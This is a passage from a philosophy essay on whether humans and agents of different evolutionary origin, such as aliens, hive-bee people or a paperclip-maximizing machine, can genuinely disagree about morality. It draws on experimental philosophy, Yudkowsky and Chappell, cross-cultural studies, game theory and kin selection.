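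For moral claims, Khoo and Knobe add a set of norms to the conversation. "The stabbing was wrong" is true if the norms in force in the conversation forbid the stabbing. Often the speakers have not settled which norms are in force. We can represent such a conversation by a set of two possible contexts, S = {c₁, c₂}, which agree on all the facts. The norms of c₁ forbid the stabbing and those of c₂ allow it. A sentence is true in S if it is true in both contexts, false if it is false in both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

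When Jim says that the stabbing was wrong, he proposes to reduce S to {c₁}. The Pentar, who says that it was not wrong, proposes to reduce it to {c₂}. These proposals are incompatible because no non-empty set fits both, so the speakers disagree. If neither gives way, S still contains both contexts, and neither speaker has said anything false.

But neither has said anything true, which fits poorly with asking participants whether both judgments could be *correct*. Khoo and Knobe have a second version that fits better. When one Mamilon speaks to another, their shared norms may allow the stabbing, which would make the claim true in their conversation. When Jim interrupts, he starts a new conversation, and the Mamilon's proposal carries over into it and conflicts with his. Khoo and Knobe aim only to show that such a theory is possible, and they say other theories, including Plunkett and Sundell's,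 could also explain their results.

On this account, as on the attitude test, a low chance of shared meaning does not make disagreement unlikely. A human and a Pentar disagree if they propose incompatible norms to each other. But the account covers only parties in conversation, and Khoo and Knobe largely set aside whether two parties who never meet can disagree. The account also assumes that speakers propose norms as guides for living. A Pentar that uses "wrong" to report on the supply of pentagons is not proposing such a norm, even when it is talking to Jim.

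### What these answers are evidence of

Khoo and Knobe say that their data concern language, not moral truth. They imagine researchers who want to know what "here" means in English. One speaker says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and a speaker somewhere else says that the speed of light here is different. If English speakers think that both could be right, the researchers learn something about what "here" means, even if physics shows that the speed is the same in both places.

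Khoo and Knobe argue against the theory that the meaning of "wrong" alone guarantees that one party is saying something false whenever one calls an act wrong and the other denies it. If this theory were true, competent speakers should always say that someone must be incorrect, but they don't always do so. An objectivist can reply that participants understand the word but have false beliefs about morality. For example, the philosopher Michael Smith argues that all fully informed and rational people would end up with the same values. Even if he is right, people don't learn this by learning English. So we can't determine from the experiments whether the Pentar is wrong about killing a child.

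People's answers are not very stable, which weakens them even as evidence about meaning. Beebe reports an experiment in which people preparing to win an argument were more likely to say that one side must be mistaken than people preparing to learn from it. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, review several dozen studies and find that most people give objectivist answers on some moral issues and not on others. When they asked people to choose among descriptions of several theories of morality, about nine in ten responses favoured a non-objectivist one. They report that other researchers have replicated the original Mamilon and Pentar results, including with children, but worry that stories about murdering an ugly child or aliens obsessed with pentagons are too unrealistic or comical to generalise from.

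The wish to seem tolerant might also lead people to say that both sides could be right. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues suggest this in *Signaling (in)tolerance* as one explanation for the answers about distant cultures and aliens, although they also find Sousa and colleagues' criticism of those results convincing. Their participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists. But participants' answers did not change when they were told that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, so it is unclear how much the wish to seem tolerant matters.

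These results give some support for assigning a low value to the second factor in the argument from evolution, the chance that a human and a Pentar are addressing the same question given that their basic values conflict. An average rating of 3.2 out of 7 cannot be converted into a probability, but it suggests that many people hesitate to treat the two as giving rival answers to one question. The support is much weaker if 70% side with Sam once they know that the Pentar understands what it is judging. Bostrom's paperclip machine would presumably understand this too, since it is superintelligent.

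The same 70% mildly supports the reply that values can be mistaken, since these participants apparently had no trouble supposing that a member of another species was wrong about a moral matter. The result is not evidence about whether they could suppose the same of humans, because Sousa and colleagues left out the option that only the Pentar is correct. They thought it plausible that nobody would seriously choose it.

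## The argument from a shared human psychology

The participants who sided with Sam against a well-informed Pentar treated the two as giving rival answers to one question. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this is the right way to think about two humans and the wrong way to think about a human and a Pentar. The biology comes from *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* and the account of moral words from *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

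1. A complex trait depends on many genes working together, so in a species that reproduces sexually, nearly every member has it.
2. Human moral judgment comes from complex traits of this kind.
3. Nearly all humans therefore have the same moral machinery.
4. When someone calls an act right, "right" refers to what her own moral machinery would approve of if she knew all the facts and had followed every valid argument.
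5. The same machinery, given the same facts and arguments, approves of much the same things.
6. So two humans who argue about what is right are usually talking about one thing, and either of them can be mistaken about it.
7. An agent with a different origin has different machinery, which would approve of different things.
8. So when such an agent and a human seem to disagree about what is right, they are talking about different things.

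Yudkowsky concentrates on the biology and the theory of meaning. He says less about step 5, the claim that the same machinery leads to the same values, and this is the argument's weakest step.

If the argument works, disputes among humans are genuine because their common origin gave them the same moral machinery. When two people disagree about abortion, one of them is wrong, however far apart their views are, because there is a fact about what their shared machinery would approve of. No such fact connects a human with a Pentar, so they can't disagree about what is right, even if they use the same word. Origin matters only as evidence of what machinery an agent has, though. If engineers copied human moral machinery into a computer, its disputes with us would be genuine, and a human born with different machinery would be unable to disagree with us about what is right.

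The argument also depends on whether we compare people's values before or after idealisation, the imagined correction of their views by full information and faultless reflection. On Yudkowsky's account, two humans whose basic values conflict today genuinely disagree as long as idealisation would bring those values together. If their values would still conflict afterwards, they are talking past each other. So the argument shows at most that few everyday conflicts over basic values would survive idealisation, not that such conflicts are rare among humans.

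### Why a species shares its complex traits

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky imagines a trait that needs six genes, each of which a tenth of the population carries. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that somebody has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each gene then does its carriers almost no good, so selection won't make any of them more common. (Humans have two copies of most genes. If a tenth of the copies in the population were the useful kind and one was enough, the chance would be about one in 21,000, which is still hopeless.)

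Complex traits avoid this problem by evolving one gene at a time. A commenter under the essay objected that the first gene need not be nearly universal before selection favours the second. If a fifth of the population has the first gene, a second gene that depends on it still brings a fifth of its full benefit. That is correct, but the benefit shrinks further with each additional gene the trait requires. Even if 90% of people carried each of six genes, only 53% would carry all six, and selection would keep favouring each gene until nearly everybody had all six.

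Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had already made this argument in more detail. They compare an organism to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose makes no difference, and the engine still runs with a slightly better or worse part, but a radically different part stops it unless the other parts change too. For the same reason, human stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share a basic design. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of minds. They suppose, for example, that everyone has a mechanism regulating aggression, and that some people's genes set it to go off more easily, giving them a "shorter fuse".

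The only exception Yudkowsky allows is that men and women could differ in emotional makeup where selection has pulled them in opposite directions. Tooby and Cosmides consider other possibilities, such as "hawks" who escalate fights and "doves" who back down, since both types can persist in one population. They argue that separate sets of genes can't code for such types, because sexual reproduction would scramble the sets. But every member of a species could carry the instructions for both types, with a single gene or something in the environment determining which one develops. For example, a female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet.

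Members of one species can therefore share universal genes and still have very different minds. Among the hive-bee people, queens and workers could carry the same genes but have different consciences. In humans, however, Tooby and Cosmides found no evidence of physiologically distinct types apart from age and sex, and they thought any purely psychological types would differ far less than men and women do. The biology supports fairly well the idea that humans share their moral machinery, provided that moral judgment comes from complex adaptations. Yudkowsky says his reasoning applies to the brain's complex adaptations in general, but he does not argue separately that moral judgment is one of them.

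### What Bob's "wrong" is about

Chappell doubted that the theory of meaning in step 4 allowed for moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's claim is true whenever his own norms prohibit abortion, Sally has nothing to dispute, since she can agree that his norms prohibit it. But she plainly is disputing something. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky's theory was not an analysis of morality.

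Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can't tell what his own morality prohibits just by inspecting it. He compared a person's morality to a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer. One with only six states and two symbols writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, which nobody could tell by glancing at its short description. Bob could similarly be wrong about his own morality. He might have a false belief about what fetuses are aware of. He might have settled on a definition of personhood while confused about consciousness, which would distort what he values for its own sake as well as his choice of means. A Christian upbringing whose influence he now rejects could still be affecting his judgment without his noticing.

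Yudkowsky then has Bob and Sally work out what they are arguing about. Sally asks whether Bob thinks most humans could be persuaded that abortion is wrong. He does, but she thinks most would agree with her if they knew what she knows and had heard the same arguments. Bob infers that they have a moral disagreement. Sally points out that this doesn't strictly follow, because neither of them can inspect their own morality well enough to be sure the two match. Bob answers that their moralities need only be "similar up to the third decimal place", or similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. They decide to assume they are arguing about the same question until someone proves otherwise.

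That leaves four possibilities, depending on the verdict each of them would reach after idealisation.

| Bob's idealised verdict on abortion | Sally's idealised verdict | Result on Yudkowsky's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | They disagree, and Sally is mistaken |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | They disagree, and Bob is mistaken |
| Wrong | Not wrong | They talk past each other, and neither is mistaken |
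| Not wrong | Wrong | They talk past each other, and both are mistaken |

The last row is odd because Bob and Sally would each have to change their minds, yet they would end up just as far apart as before.

### Chappell's rejoinder

Chappell explained in the comments that he had meant a case in which Bob's norms really do prohibit abortion and nobody disputes this. Showing that Bob *could* misjudge his own morality doesn't help in that case. Yudkowsky had considered this reading and accepted that if Sally's morality really did allow abortion, the two would simply be following different algorithms. He also said that Chappell could treat the existence of moral disagreement as an apparent datum, but not as a premise beyond question. Chappell answered that even if the existence of moral disagreement was open to question, denying it would still count seriously against a theory.

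*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* argues that if Bob and Sally have fundamentally different moralities, they can't even disagree about which one *should* guide people, because they also mean different things by "should". The same goes for Yudkowsky's paperclip and pencil maximizers, which "are not disagreeing about anything". He argues that once you take away every particular standard, no bare notion of "should" remains for the two machines to have different opinions about.

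Chappell thinks that the standards common to all fully reasonable agents do remain. A commenter called Carl objected that this only moves the problem. A superintelligent pencil maximizer could understand human ethics better than any human and still want pencils. If Chappell calls it unreasonable, he seems to be using a notion of reasonableness that happens to be his own, or his species'. Chappell replied that he takes reasonableness as basic and does not try to define it. He added that an agent could pursue its goals well and update its beliefs well by the rules of probability, and still be unreasonable because it started from absurd expectations, such as that the future will be unlike the past.

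The example suggests that being reasonable involves more than efficiency. But an agent with those expectations will keep making false predictions and failing at its own projects, whereas a pencil maximizer need not fail at anything it is trying to do. The pencil maximizer would have to be unreasonable in some other way, and Chappell says only that the explanation of that way has to stop somewhere.

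Chappell's objection is more persuasive about two humans than about two machines. We can easily accept that the machines have nothing to argue about, but this is much harder to accept about Bob and Sally after they have both checked every fact and argument. Yudkowsky can partly answer the objection by making the psychological claim that such pairs of humans are rare or don't exist. How alike people are also matters for David Lewis's dispositional theory of value, on which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

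### Psychopaths

Psychopaths, who show little empathy or remorse, might differ fundamentally from other people. In their review *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 1.2% of adults are psychopaths, based only on studies that used the standard clinical checklist.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky proposes that a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him a non-psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take a pill to repair his own ability to care about people if he learned it was damaged, but he allows that some psychopaths might refuse.

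A commenter objected that Yudkowsky wants the pill only because he already cares about people. Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining damage to that care rather than its total absence, and that he values humanity and wants to stay with it. Another commenter then asked whether he would take a pill to care *less* about others if he found that he cared more than most people. This is a good question because wanting to be like other people is different from wanting to be good, and someone who only wanted to be like others would have to take both pills.

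If a psychopath would refuse the pill even after idealisation, the theory treats him much like a Pentar. If he says that torture is permissible, and he is right about his own idealised morality, what he says is true. We can still lock him up, but we can't say that he has made a moral mistake. Chappell's view lets us say that he has, which many people will count in its favour.

Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths grasp moral wrongness. James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, found that psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, as other offenders did. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a version of this test that made it harder to look good by calling everything a moral wrong.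 The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

The later result makes it less likely that psychopaths are unable to recognize the distinction. But you can sort acts as other people do just by knowing about their morality, and a superintelligent paperclip machine would presumably make no mistakes. So the experiment doesn't show whether psychopaths mean what we mean by "wrong", or whether they would take the pill.

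### The same machinery with different values

Ordinary variation between people is harder to dismiss than psychopaths, who may be rare enough to set aside as damaged. A commenter under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gave the example of pity. Nearly everyone can feel it, but some people feel a great deal and others very little, so knowing that the mechanism is universal hardly helps predict how much a given person will feel.

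Differences of degree can produce opposite moral verdicts. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on all the facts, and both value loyalty to family and fairness to strangers. Anna gives loyalty a weight of 0.6 and fairness a weight of 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. If hiring a cousin would serve loyalty exactly as much as it would harm fairness, Anna will approve and Ben won't, even though they have the same mental machinery. Tooby and Cosmides may be right that most heritable differences in personality have no adaptive function of their own, but such differences can still reverse how people rank their options.

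Bob's standard of similarity up to the third decimal place therefore works better for some questions than for others. Small differences in how people weigh considerations won't matter when a father kills a healthy child for being unattractive, because so little counts in favor of the killing. They matter when the considerations are closely balanced, as they probably are in many of the questions people argue about. So the argument is strongest on questions that humans rarely dispute.

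Twin studies suggest that some differences in moral and political attitudes are partly genetic. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), Alford, Funk and Hibbing compared the answers of identical and fraternal twins on 28 issues, including abortion and the death penalty. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins agree more often, genes are a likely reason. Heritability, the share of the variation in answers associated with genetic variation, averaged about 0.32.

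The method works only if identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect their attitudes, and critics dispute this. People can also give different answers about the death penalty without having different basic values. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if people shared a psychology that varied slightly from person to person.

Experience may matter even more than genes. A commenter under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* described a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as possible of whatever object it is given. Two such machines with identical hardware will have different goals if one is given a pencil and the other a paperclip. Until a machine is given an object, nothing determines what it would value after idealisation. The commenter suspected that humans are partly like this, and that people from different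 cultures might never agree on whether it is better to die with honour or to live in disgrace.

Another commenter applied a similar idea to abortion, arguing that evolved feelings of approval and disgust don't settle the question because our ancestors probably didn't face it. Some people compare abortion to helping a fellow member of the tribe and accept it, while others compare it to infanticide and reject it. Yudkowsky asked why people with the same feelings would direct them at different things once both sides knew everything about the developing fetus, and he noted that quite a few hunter-gatherer tribes practise infanticide as birth control. One possible answer is that the comparison people learn first shapes how they respond to all later information. The infanticide example doesn't obviously support Yudkowsky's position, since many other societies strongly condemn the practice.

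When another commenter asked how sure he was that most human moral disagreement came from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't claim to be sure. He expected any lasting differences to follow sex, age and types of brain damage rather than religion. One commenter thought cultural differences would fade as people learned about the cultures they could have grown up in. Perhaps they would, but someone who learns about a different upbringing still has to evaluate it with values that her own upbringing helped form.

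### Moral rules in 60 societies

The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which Yudkowsky cites in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, is some direct evidence on how much values vary. The list includes making promises, keeping secrets and sexual jealousy. But people everywhere can make promises and still disagree about when it is all right to break one.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement on moral rules themselves. On their theory, morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They therefore predicted that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. To test this, they searched more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies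 for passages about these behaviours and noted whether people regarded the behaviours as good or bad.

They found 962 moral verdicts, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world, though not all seven were recorded for every society.

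This agreement about what is good is striking, but Curry and his colleagues did not measure how much weight people give to each rule. Two societies could praise both loyalty to kin and fair division, yet one could always put kin first and the other fairness. People who agree about helping their group may also disagree about who belongs to it. The study also doesn't separate behaviour that people value for its own sake from behaviour they value as a means. And if the need to cooperate explains the agreement, some other social species might end up with similar rules, and a different origin would then be weaker evidence of different values.

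Other researchers have found more variation. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, asked people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to judge harmful acts such as theft. People in every society gave some weight to whether the person had acted on purpose, but some societies gave it much more weight than others did.

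Such differences between societies probably don't come from different genes. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85% of human genetic variation is within local groups, 8% is between tribes or nations within a race, and 7% is between races. So moral diversity is only weak evidence against the claim that humans share a moral psychology. It is evidence against the claim that this psychology leads everyone to the same values, but only if the differences would remain after idealisation.

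The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral difference that did not depend on differing factual beliefs when he studied the Hopi of Arizona (*Hopi Ethics*, 1954). Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, often injuring or killing them, and many adults saw nothing seriously wrong with it. Brandt searched for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He thought he might have discovered a basic difference in attitude.

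Even so, agreement about the facts is only one part of idealisation. It is hard to know whether the Hopi, or the Americans Brandt compared them with, had vividly imagined what the bird goes through, and either group might have changed its mind if it had. The near-unanimous verdicts that Curry and his colleagues collected have a similar limitation, because people who agree on a rule now might disagree about it after more thought.

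## Whether natural selection would give other species similar values

Curry and his colleagues attribute the agreement among human societies to the problems of cooperation they all face. Other social species face many of the same problems. Their members would also do better if they shared food, kept bargains and avoided pointless fights, so selection might give them norms like ours even on a planet where life is otherwise very different. This convergence claim casts doubt on Yudkowsky's premise that an agent with a different origin approves of different things. If the claim is right, a human and an alien, like two humans, probably have basic values that don't conflict, so they are unlikely to disagree about them.

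The claim also makes the Pentars look unlikely, because a creature that spends its energy on pentagons will usually leave fewer offspring than a rival that spends it on food, mates and young. However, in an exchange collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow points out that traits like the peacock's feathers evolve because they attract mates. If Pentars chose mates who made good pentagons, they might come to value pentagons for their own sake. Selection would still work against a Pentar that made more pentagons than it needed to win a mate, or that cared about little else.

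### Who expects convergence

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks aliens are probably less weird than we expect, according to *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Garget's University of Cambridge feature on his book of the same name. Kershenbaum studies wolves and dolphins, which make very similar whistles although they are only distantly related. He says such sounds are the best way to send information over long distances. In a passage quoted in a review on the bookseller NHBS's website, he also counts cooperation among the "solutions to universal problems". But he does not expect aliens to be gentle, and he says in another passage, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, that large-scale cooperation may require violence.

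The philosopher Holmes Rolston III is more optimistic and suggests in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But aliens would discover relativity because their observations would correct their mistakes. If moral truths don't cause anyone's moral beliefs, as Klenk's second corollary implies, aliens would have to arrive at the Golden Rule in some other way, such as through similar selection pressures.

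Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that aliens would think as we do, which doesn't mean they would share our values. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so Minsky, a computer scientist, expects any intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. He also thinks that some ideas, such as those of arithmetic, have no equally simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines. Most got stuck in loops, and others stopped or erased their input. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string. Minsky infers that evolution, which also starts with simple things, will arrive at arithmetic before any alternative.

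He tentatively extends the idea to concepts we could use to arrange trade. But he calls his arguments very weak, assumes that the aliens want to cooperate, and says the arguments may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution. Even if the arguments succeed, a superintelligent paperclip machine could have all these concepts and still want only paperclips.

Michael Ruse's essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" came out in the same 1985 volume as Minsky's. According to Asla (2017), Ruse doubts that the prohibition of rape holds on every planet, since it may depend on contingent facts such as humans having sexes. But Asla also reports that Ruse proposes common ground with aliens in the Greatest Happiness principle, the principle that we should promote as much happiness as possible.

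These two positions are compatible. Creatures that release eggs and sperm into the sea would have no use for a rule against rape, but they could care about each other's suffering as much as we do. Their rules would differ from ours because their circumstances differ, but their basic values might be the same. To find a difference in basic values, we would need a species that knew an act caused the same suffering and did not mind.

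In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson criticise philosophers for treating ethical premises like mathematical ones, as if they were independent of human evolution. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, the historian of science Richards (2019) takes them to presume that an alien race could have a radically different moral system. Richards agrees with Darwin that morality comes from an evolved capacity, but he thinks that such a moral system is impossible and that we can't even coherently conceive of one.

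Darwin's hive-bees are an obvious problem for Richards, because we seem to have no trouble conceiving of them. He could reply that their morality is not *fundamentally* different from ours, since their duty to kill serves the community, as many human duties do. But this reply fails for bees that value the killing for its own sake.

### When returning favours pays

The best case for convergence comes from game theory, because its results don't depend on what the players are made of. Suppose two animals meet and each can either share food or keep it. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome adds to an animal's expected number of offspring.

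| | The other shares | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 3 | 0 |
| **You keep** | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each animal does better by keeping its food, whatever the other does, but if both keep their food, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both shared. If they never meet again, selection favours keeping.

Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability *w* that the same two animals meet again. A reciprocator shares at the first meeting and then copies whatever its partner did last time. Two reciprocators share every time, so each can expect

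3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A cheat that always keeps its food gets 5 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and 1 at every later one, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). This is no better than a reciprocator's total if *w* is at least 1/2. Another cheat alternates between keeping and sharing. It gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²), which is no better than a reciprocator's total if *w* is at least 2/3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved that if neither of these strategies can beat reciprocity in a population of reciprocators, no other strategy can. With these payoffs, reciprocity is therefore stable when the chance of meeting again is at least two in three.

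If *w* is 0.9, for example, a reciprocator among reciprocators gets 30, the alternating cheat gets about 26, and the constant cheat gets 14. But a population of constant cheats is stable too, because they get 10 from each other, while a lone reciprocator among them gets only 9. Reciprocators can spread through such a population if the proportion *p* of their partnerships that are with each other is above 1/21, since 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is then greater than 10.

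As the convergence claim holds, selection can favour returning favours in any species whose members keep meeting and can recognise each other, but it will not necessarily do so. The same payoffs can lead to a population of cheats, and reciprocity never gets started in a species whose members rarely meet twice. The game also does not specify what the animals cooperate to do. For example, two animals that take turns keeping watch while the other robs a third animal's nest could have exactly these payoffs.

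### Families and hives

Animals also help relatives who never return the favour. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained this with a rule, on which selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a recent ancestor.

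In humans, relatedness (*r*) is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. Suppose that giving away food lowers the giver's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. Selection favours giving it to a full sibling, because 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1, but not to a half-sibling (0.75) or a first cousin (0.375). This fits the human pattern of caring most about close family.

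The same rule gives strange results in a beehive. A male bee develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Two daughters of the same queen and male therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, because they have no father.

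But honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. If *n* males father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between workers is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). It falls from 0.75 with one father to 0.5 with two and 0.3 with ten.

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (0.375) than to the queen's son (0.25). If the queen has mated ten times, the first figure drops to 0.15 and the second stays the same. Selection then favours workers who eat each other's eggs, which leaves more room for the queen's, and honeybee workers do this. A woman who killed her sister's baby would get no comparable genetic benefit, because her mother would not have another child in its place.

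Darwin's example of killing brothers has more to do with reproduction than with relatedness. A male honeybee does no work in the hive, and by autumn he has almost no chance of mating. Keeping him alive uses up honey and gives him hardly any extra offspring, so *b* is close to zero and *rb* will be smaller than *c* however high *r* is. Workers drive the males out to die. The workers also die when they sting a mammal in defence of the hive, but they lose few offspring because they would have had few anyway.

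If bees like these had human intellect, they might well think of egg-eating and suicidal defence as duties. Barkow imagines another species, whose young hatch alone and start to learn from others only later, so nobody knows whose children are whose. He expects such a species to have no concept of parenthood and no inherited rank. Its members would presumably also lack parental duties.

### Behaviour, sentiments and beliefs

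Two species could be alike in how they behave, in the sentiments that make them behave that way, or in what they believe about right and wrong. The repeated game directly models only behaviour. Its payoffs depend on who shares, and an animal gets the same 30 whatever its reasons for sharing.

Suppose a human, an alien and the paperclip machine all return favours. The human does it out of gratitude. The alien feels no goodwill towards anyone but dislikes being in debt, much as we dislike being hungry. The machine has no feelings and keeps its bargains with steel suppliers because it calculates that it will get more steel that way. The human may also believe that breaking a promise is wrong even when nobody would find out. The machine need not believe that anything is wrong, and it will cheat its suppliers as soon as it no longer needs them.

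The possibility of such cheating gives some reason to expect sentiments to converge as well. If animals can tell who is honest only out of calculation, they will choose other partners, and selection will favour those who really feel loyalty or guilt. The economist Robert Frank made an argument like this in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). It seems plausible for species whose members can read each other's feelings, but individuals who fake feelings well would also prosper.

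Even shared sentiments would not guarantee shared beliefs. Darwin's bees have sympathy and a conscience, and they believe they ought to kill their brothers. Two peoples who both feel guilty about breaking promises might also have different basic values. One might object to the harm done to the other party, while the other might think a promise must be kept even if breaking it would be better for everyone involved. They would behave alike as long as breaking promises did harm.

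The forum post *Alien Axiology* argues that all intelligent life tends towards a single framework of values, and compares this to the way eyes have evolved independently many times. But eyes are useful for almost any purpose, so species with conflicting goals can both evolve them. Hawks and rabbits both see well, for example, even though hawks hunt rabbits.

Partial convergence may be the worst outcome for the argument from evolution. If selection often gives social species a conscience and a word like "duty", but not the same duties, then aliens would tend to resemble the hive-bee people more than the Pentars, and the hive-bee people are the hardest case for the argument.

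### Concern for outsiders

Reciprocity and kinship give a species little reason to care about strangers it will never need. An animal gains by returning favours only if its partner can return them too, and under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping only relatives. Barkow suggests that competition between groups made humans cooperative within their own group and quick to turn against outsiders. He thinks aliens who evolved this way would be ethnocentric. He thinks those who evolved in competition with a rival intelligent species might be worse, because they might feel automatic hostility to any other intelligent species and consider peace with it insane.

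Hanson makes a similar point in the same exchange. He says that people have become better at avoiding pointless fights but also quicker to take advantage of those who can't fight back, and that aliens who treat their equals well may still treat humans badly. Asla recounts such a case from the philosopher Joel Kupperman, who imagined aliens called Throgs that conquer the Earth and find that they enjoy watching humans being skinned alive. The Throgs recognise only duties that come from agreements between equals or from the conditions of Throg life, so the philosophers sent to argue with them fail to change their minds.

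Humans sometimes care about distant strangers and other animals, so selection does not rule out concern for outsiders. But of all the parts of morality, this concern is the one the convergence claim gives us least reason to expect in aliens. It would also matter most in a dispute between them and us, since each side would be an outsider to the other.

The claim also doesn't apply to agents that selection did not produce, such as the paperclip machine. Its goal would be a poor one for an evolving animal, but that doesn't make the machine less likely to exist. Selection could act on it later if it made imperfect copies of itself that competed for materials. Copies that used less steel for paperclips and more for further copies would then become more common.

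### Whether a species outgrows its origins

Barkow and Hanson disagree about how long a species' origins would keep shaping its values. Barkow tries to predict what aliens are like from the conditions in which they evolved. Hanson (2014), in *Adapted Aliens*, replies that this might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of us. But he argues that most would be millions or billions of years ahead, and would have adapted to conditions created by their own technology. Since physics is the same everywhere, he expects very old species to have become physically similar. He also expects them to have given up sexual reproduction and to design their successors deliberately. Their goals would help them survive and compete, which would make them very patient, and very selfish about whatever units they reproduce by.

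In *Evolution Won't Go Away*, Barkow argues that species change because of selection pressures, not the passage of time. Sharks have been around for 450 million years, and humans still share their basic emotions with chimpanzees after five to seven million years apart. An advanced species can also adapt its environment to itself. It could redesign its own psychology, but Barkow asks why it would want to, since its children would then be aliens to it. He says people might want less aggressive children, but not children who couldn't defend themselves. He is less sure about self-aware machines with their own goals.

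In his rejoinder, Hanson (2014) agrees that time alone changes nothing, but says that new technology is itself a new environment. Creatures that control their surroundings are still subject to selection, because those that use their control to leave more descendants will become more common. Only very broad coordination could stop this. Even a world government set up to prevent change might fail. If a majority of voters controlled it, selection would favour creatures that were good at winning majorities.

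Hanson has the stronger argument. Sharks have not had to adapt to technology of their own making. And even if nearly everyone in a species refused to change their psychology, the few who accepted could eventually outnumber the rest if the change helped them reproduce. But Barkow asks why anyone would want alien children, and not wanting them would give a species a motive to coordinate against such changes. Hanson allows that a species might take complete control of its evolution early and keep its original character, but he guesses that species would usually gain that control only after a great deal of adaptation.

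If Hanson is right, species with different origins would come to share the values of patience and competitive selfishness over millions of years, making them more like each other but not more like present-day humans. Our descendants would be subject to the same pressures, so a human today might have a greater conflict of basic values with a descendant a million years from now than that descendant would have with an equally old alien.

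## Whether very different agents can mean the same thing by "wrong"

If selection doesn't lead other species to our values, a human and a hive-bee person will probably have conflicting basic values, and the first factor in the argument's product will often be high. Whether the two genuinely disagree then depends on whether they mean the same thing by "wrong", and the chance that they do is the second factor. Even a complete history of how the hive-bee people came to feel remorse would not settle this without a view in metasemantics, the study of what makes a word or thought mean what it does.

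### A causal theory of "wrong"

The theory that most helps the argument from evolution began as an answer to the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1903 Moore argued that goodness can't be a natural property such as pleasantness. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood both words would know that pleasant things are good, just as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried. But someone who understands both words can always wonder whether something pleasant is good.

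Geirsson's *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* (2005) recounts how philosophers of language found a way around this argument in the 1970s. On an older theory, the name "Thales" means something like "the Greek philosopher who held that all is water", and refers to whoever fits that description. On the causal theory of reference, "Thales" refers to a particular man because somebody once gave him that name and later speakers passed it on, each intending to refer to the same man. The name would refer to him even if he had never said anything about water. The word "water" works similarly. People used it for the liquid around them for centuries before chemists discovered that the liquid was H₂O. So a competent speaker can wonder whether water is H₂O, even though it is.

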